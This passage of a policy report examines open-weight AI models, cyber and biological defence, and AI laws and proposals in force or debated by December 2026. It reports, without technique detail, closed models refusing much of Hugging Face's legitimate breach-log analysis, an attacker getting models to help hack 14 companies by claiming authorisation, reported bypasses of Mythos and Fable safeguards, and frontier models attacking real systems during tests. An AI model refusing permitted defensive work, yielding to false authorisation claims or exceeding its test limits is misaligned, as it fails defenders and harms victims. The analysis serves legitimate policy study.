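Saxe's account fits large companies better than it fits curl, whose maintainers don't need more computing power to produce more reports. His account also relies heavily on monitoring. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models the work was authorised, and they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that a model can't tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing who is asking and why. Like Saxe, he thinks governments should concentrate on tightening security, because they can't keep dangerous models away from criminals.

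Much of what Saxe wants defenders to fix is basic: administration pages open to the internet, accounts protected only by a password, software with known flaws, and staff with more access than they need. AI can speed up this work, but organisations could have done most of it years ago. Those that haven't are unlikely to do it with another three months unless somebody pays for the work or requires it.

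### The defender that closed models refused

Hugging Face's response to the July breach is the best-known example of an open-weight model helping a defender. The company's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the main points. Staff first sent the attack logs to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

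Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had "refused a large part of that work", so they did some of it. Hugging Face had also already detected the intrusion with the help of AI, so the open-weight model was crucial only for the investigation that followed.

Hugging Face says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises choosing a capable model that can run privately and testing it before an attack happens. Special access to closed models could solve part of the problem. Since May, Anthropic has let verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic has since combined this scheme with Glasswing into three levels of access. But a victim would have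 to join before the attack, and would still be sending sensitive logs to another company.

The case is therefore good evidence against banning all capable open-weight models, but weaker evidence against restricting only the most dangerous ones. Hugging Face needed a model that could read logs, and GLM-5.2 could do that even though it is worse than Mythos Preview at building attacks.

### Why biology is different

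In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that biology favours attackers and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as an example. Companies developed the vaccines quickly, but making and distributing billions of doses took much longer.

Vaccines are also only one defence. Toner offers a list of others, as a sketch and not as expert advice, that includes stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and screening of *DNA synthesis*, the manufacture of DNA to order. A company that screens orders checks whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it. Filters and better ventilation can remove germs from indoor air.

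The table compares four of these. Apart from the time to develop a vaccine, the times are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Defence | Slowest part | Likely time | Can it start before anyone knows the pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Trials, production and distribution | Just under a year at best to develop, longer to distribute | Partly, by building factories and developing broad vaccines |
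| DNA synthesis screening | Getting every supplier to take part | Months for one company, years for a worldwide system | Yes |
| Disease surveillance | Setting up laboratories and regular sampling | Years to cover a country | Yes |
| Cleaner indoor air | Equipping millions of buildings | Weeks for portable filters, years for new ventilation | Yes |

At national scale, each of these would take longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed in general ability and hacking. On the one laboratory test mentioned earlier, they hardly trailed at all.

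However, the attacker's advantage is smaller than Amodei suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill, and the laboratory trial with novices supports the last point. Defenders can act at each of these stages without knowing which model the attacker used. They have fewer such opportunities against a criminal hacker, who often needs only a computer and a target.

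A slowdown could be worth more in biology than in software because most biological defences don't depend on having the newest model. A school can install air filters at any time, so it benefits from any delay in attackers gaining the ability to engineer pathogens, even if defenders don't get new models any further ahead of attackers.

Extra time could also be worth less, because a few months is a small part of a programme that takes years. Suppose a country starts a three-year programme in January 2027 and a dangerous ability becomes downloadable in January 2029. The country is then exposed for a year, until the programme finishes. Delaying the ability by six months would halve that period, but with a pass-through of one half, this would require slowing the frontier by a year. Starting the programme six months earlier would also halve the period, without any slowdown at the frontier.

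Governments have already had a good deal of warning. Toner quotes OpenAI's safety report on Deep Research, a tool released in February 2025, as saying that the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the adaptation buffer for that ability had already begun. More time has passed since then than most of the proposed slowdowns would gain. She also cites the DNA screening rules in President Biden's AI order of October 2023. A change of government, rather than a shortage of time, ended that order when President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later.

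### What evidence would settle it

For software, the most useful test would be to have GLM-5.3 search for flaws in the programs that Glasswing had already searched. If it found few that attackers could still exploit, the head start would have worked. If it found many that Anthropic already knew about, the problem would be fixing flaws, and if it found many new ones, defenders would have needed more time with the better model. Researchers would have to test the versions people run, because Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when a patch is available, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

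Governments could run drills to test their biological defences. Investigators could place disguised orders with DNA suppliers and see how many went through. Health agencies could measure how long they took to notice a simulated outbreak or to get filters into a hundred schools. Repeating the drills every six months would show whether defences were improving and how much another six months might add. If the results hardly changed, a longer delay would probably achieve little without more money or a legal duty to act.

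## Which models do current laws and proposals cover?

Most rules in force or agreed by December 2026 target large American companies at the frontier. They do little about a cheaper model that matches last year's best, particularly if a Chinese developer publishes it. Which models a rule covers depends mainly on its *trigger*, the fact about a model or its developer that makes the rule apply.

### Four kinds of trigger

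A rule can apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, companies above a certain size, models that show a dangerous ability in tests, or any model a developer is about to release.

Suppose a large company with $10 billion in revenue trained the best model of 2025 with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. In 2026 it uses a stronger model internally and also sells a small translation tool. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has matched the 2025 model with a tenth of the computation and is about to publish its own model's weights. Both the internal model and the start-up's model can build cyberattacks, but the translation tool is harmless.

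| Trigger | Start-up's open-weight model | Large company's internal model | Translation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training used more than 10²⁶ calculations | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Developer earns over $500 million a year | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model can build working cyberattacks | Covered if someone tests it | Covered if someone tests it | Not covered |
| Developer is about to release the model | Covered | Not covered | Covered at launch |

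The first two triggers miss the start-up's model, although it is as capable as the world's leading model was a year earlier. Lowering the computing threshold to 10²⁵ calculations would cover it for now. But if the computation needed to train such a model fell tenfold again, another company could train an equally capable one with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and by then the lower threshold would cover many harmless models.

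SB 1047, a Californian bill discussed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was one of the first models to reason at length before answering, so some of its ability came from computing done after training.

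Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing that another model used to generate training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. Even a precise count can be a poor measure of a model's abilities. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so their training compute might not differ much, but in Anthropic's tests only GLM-5.3 could take full control of programs.

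A capability trigger fits the danger most closely, but it depends on good tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first gave GLM-5.3 less than a tenth of its eventual score because of three software settings. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that such a trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Regulators would have to require tests from everyone who might have a model with such abilities, so they would still need another trigger to decide who must test.

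### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage by company rather than by model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Spending is easier for a legislator to follow than training methods, and they expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models.

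Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drugmakers. American regulators approve medicines one by one, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory. They regulate banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an AI model may need constant monitoring after release, and that its developer may use it to build other models or guard the company's own systems.

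Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below a computing threshold. The attack on Hugging Face supports this part of the argument because it involved hundreds of cooperating agents and more than one OpenAI model. An inspector who examined each model separately could easily have missed how they behaved as a group.

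The proposal is much weaker against misuse of widely available models. A company that needs a tenth of the computing to match last year's frontier may never spend the $1 billion in a year that would trigger regulation, and a foreign company that does may ignore an American regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected a spending trigger to cover between five and ten American firms, and they regard sparing smaller companies as an advantage. Sparing them does help competition, and it helps a regulator with few technical staff.

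Rules can combine triggers to close some of these gaps. A rule that covers developers that are large *or* have a model with a dangerous ability applies to more companies than either test would alone. A rule that covers only developers that are large *and* have a model above the computing threshold applies to fewer, and the American state laws take this narrower approach.

### The rules in December 2026

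| Rule | Status | Trigger | Stage it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Compute and revenue | Internal use and release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Compute and revenue | Mainly release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Mainly release, plus company procedures |
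| EU AI Act | Duties for general models since August 2025 | Release in the EU, with stricter duties based on compute or capability | Release, with some duties during training |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Offering a service to the public in China | Release |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Planned release of a leading closed model | Release |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Signing it | Training and release |

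SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on developers that also earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, but they don't need permission to train or release a model. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but the start-up in the example would fall below both thresholds.

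New York and Illinois have added requirements to this approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

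That consensus has critics in both directions. According to an article in Lawfare, startups dispute that the $500 million threshold spares them from compliance costs. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to protect companies from differing state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime."

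The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation because of their capabilities. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act excuses developers of open-weight models from some paperwork, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. On paper, the Act therefore covers the start-up's model in the example if the start-up offers it in Europe. The Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model, but this wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

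China's 2023 measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and developers must register their algorithms. The measures don't cover research that isn't open to the Chinese public. They mainly address what chatbots tell Chinese users, and it is less clear what they require of a company when people abroad download its model weights. More rules may follow, because China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

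The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The June executive order invites developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it exempts American open-weight models. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that officials wouldn't disclose details of the framework.

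The September accord covers more stages. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls on companies to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during both training and deployment, and to make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and a committee of independent directors oversees both. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. No Chinese company signed.

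The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company could keep every promise made so far without a completed audit.

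Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that this leaves the companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The first published standards will be a fair test of this objection, which will prove right if they only describe what each company already does.

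### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US Commerce Department's licence order of 12 June named two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rather than using any of the four triggers. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models.

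According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department acted after an American company reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking ability, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. The department's letter cited two legal powers, one over new technologies essential to national security and one over goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

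Both uses were new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders at first had to rely on Anthropic's description.

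Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days. The timeline earlier in this account dates the release to 16 June, but *US Locks Down Its Best AI; China Opens Its Own*, an unsigned article on a little-known news site, dates it to 13 June, Beijing time. Either way, anyone in the world could download a strong Chinese model while Americans couldn't use their own country's most capable public one.

The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed access to Mythos 5 for selected "trusted partners", including American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. DW reported that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the controls, and access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, 19 days after it had stopped.

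Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government relented after Anthropic added safeguards. On that account the order worked, because the threat of withholding the models led Anthropic to make them safer. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it is unclear which changes persuaded officials. Anthropic disputed that the technique for bypassing its safeguards was dangerous. It said that rival models could do the same things and that it had seen almost none of the government's evidence, according to Washington Examiner's opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The piece laments that there is no neutral way to settle such a dispute.

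*US Locks Down Its Best AI* concludes that containment speeds up China's efforts to become self-reliant. The timing alone doesn't support that conclusion. Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 long before 12 June, so the order can't be why it built the model.

GLM-5.2 could not replace the withdrawn models either, because it was only about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The order therefore kept the strongest publicly available hacking ability out of reach for 19 days, despite the release in China, which Washington had no power to stop. But it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks. Nobody has published figures on whether attacks rose or fell during the 19 days, which would probably be too short a period to tell.

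LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, considers it a serious problem that the government in this episode used powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. It thinks Congress should fix this quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers also worried about how far the government might go.

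Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already negotiated a broad draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On 23 July they and four others introduced the part on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

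### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's November outline would cover frontier models during training, internal use and release. It would start with a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

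A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help build its successors, and an agency could lengthen that wait substantially. If the law defined that phrase as, for example, a gain of ten points on some index, a company could make four improvements of five points each and never have to wait, although its model had gained 20 points. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period. Lifland assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Even so, he estimates that it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by only about 3.5 to 5 months.

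Lifland supports the assessments, the tests and the embedded evaluators. He also wants the government to have the power to block models, but expects bitter arguments over when to use it, because the science of measuring risk is still immature. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This process would at least avoid a repeat of the June order.

Anthropic had tried a more specific standard in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but that definition mainly determines what a company has to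 plan for and report.

That standard is a demanding condition for blocking a model. Investigators haven't shown that any documented cyber incident reached either figure, so a regulator would have had to prove that a model might cause something far worse than anything yet seen. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and one was "viscerally angry". Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Amodei's later phrase, "an unacceptable risk to the public", is easier for a regulator to satisfy but also easier to abuse.

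Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on frontier safety, but would let federal law override state law on more ordinary matters such as labelling AI content.

None of this is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Their leaders want to pass a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could still veto it.

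### The Sanders and Casar bill

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. When they announced the bill on 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) called it "forthcoming". *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

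The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office defines superintelligence by capability. The definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is very broad. Current models already match people at many tasks, so a court might have to decide whether the ban covers products that millions of people use. The phrase about easy modification matters for open-weight models because a developer couldn't rely on safeguards that users can remove to keep a model outside the ban.

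The new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A company that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. These penalties might deter American developers but would have little effect on developers in China, so the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls.

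### Which incidents could these rules have prevented?

The table compares the rules with the three groups of cyber incidents described earlier. Most of these rules weren't in force when the incidents happened, so the entries are judgements, which assume that each rule had been in force and that the developers it covered had obeyed it.

| Rule or proposal | People misusing closed models | Frontier models attacking real systems during tests | Incidents involving open-weight models |
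|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| RAISE Act | Unlikely | A few, if fast reports had prompted other companies to check | Unlikely |
| SB 315 | Unlikely | Some, if auditors had examined the test networks | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act | Some, by requiring developers to reduce serious risks | Unlikely, especially for models never meant for release | Unlikely |
| China's measures | No | No | Only if Beijing applied them to published weights |
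| June executive order | Unlikely, since attackers mostly used less capable models | No | No |
| An order like that of 12 June | Only with the models it named | No | No |
| September accord | Some, through better monitoring | Some, if the safety team could stop a test | Unlikely |
| Amodei's proposals | Some, through tests of safeguards | Probably some | Only if the developer was within the law's reach |
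| Sanders and Casar bill | Only with models the pause had kept from being built | Probably, if the pause began before training | Unlikely |

SB 53 is the only American rule with a substantial track record. It was in force throughout 2026 and applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it didn't prevent the thefts carried out with Claude or the attack on Hugging Face. This is unsurprising because the law requires companies to publish their safety plans but sets no minimum standard for them.

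Amodei's proposals would be most useful against accidents during tests. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have taken the alarm of 27 June more seriously than the staff who let the run continue, and the government could have ordered a halt. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four incidents of its own by the end of September. The proposals would have helped less with the first three, which began with a misunderstanding about an internet connection, because an evaluator would have prevented them only by asking the right question about the network.

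The third column is the weakest in every row because the open-weight models in those incidents came from Chinese developers. China's planned life-cycle standards could do more about this group than any American rule in the table if they include a safety test before developers publish weights.
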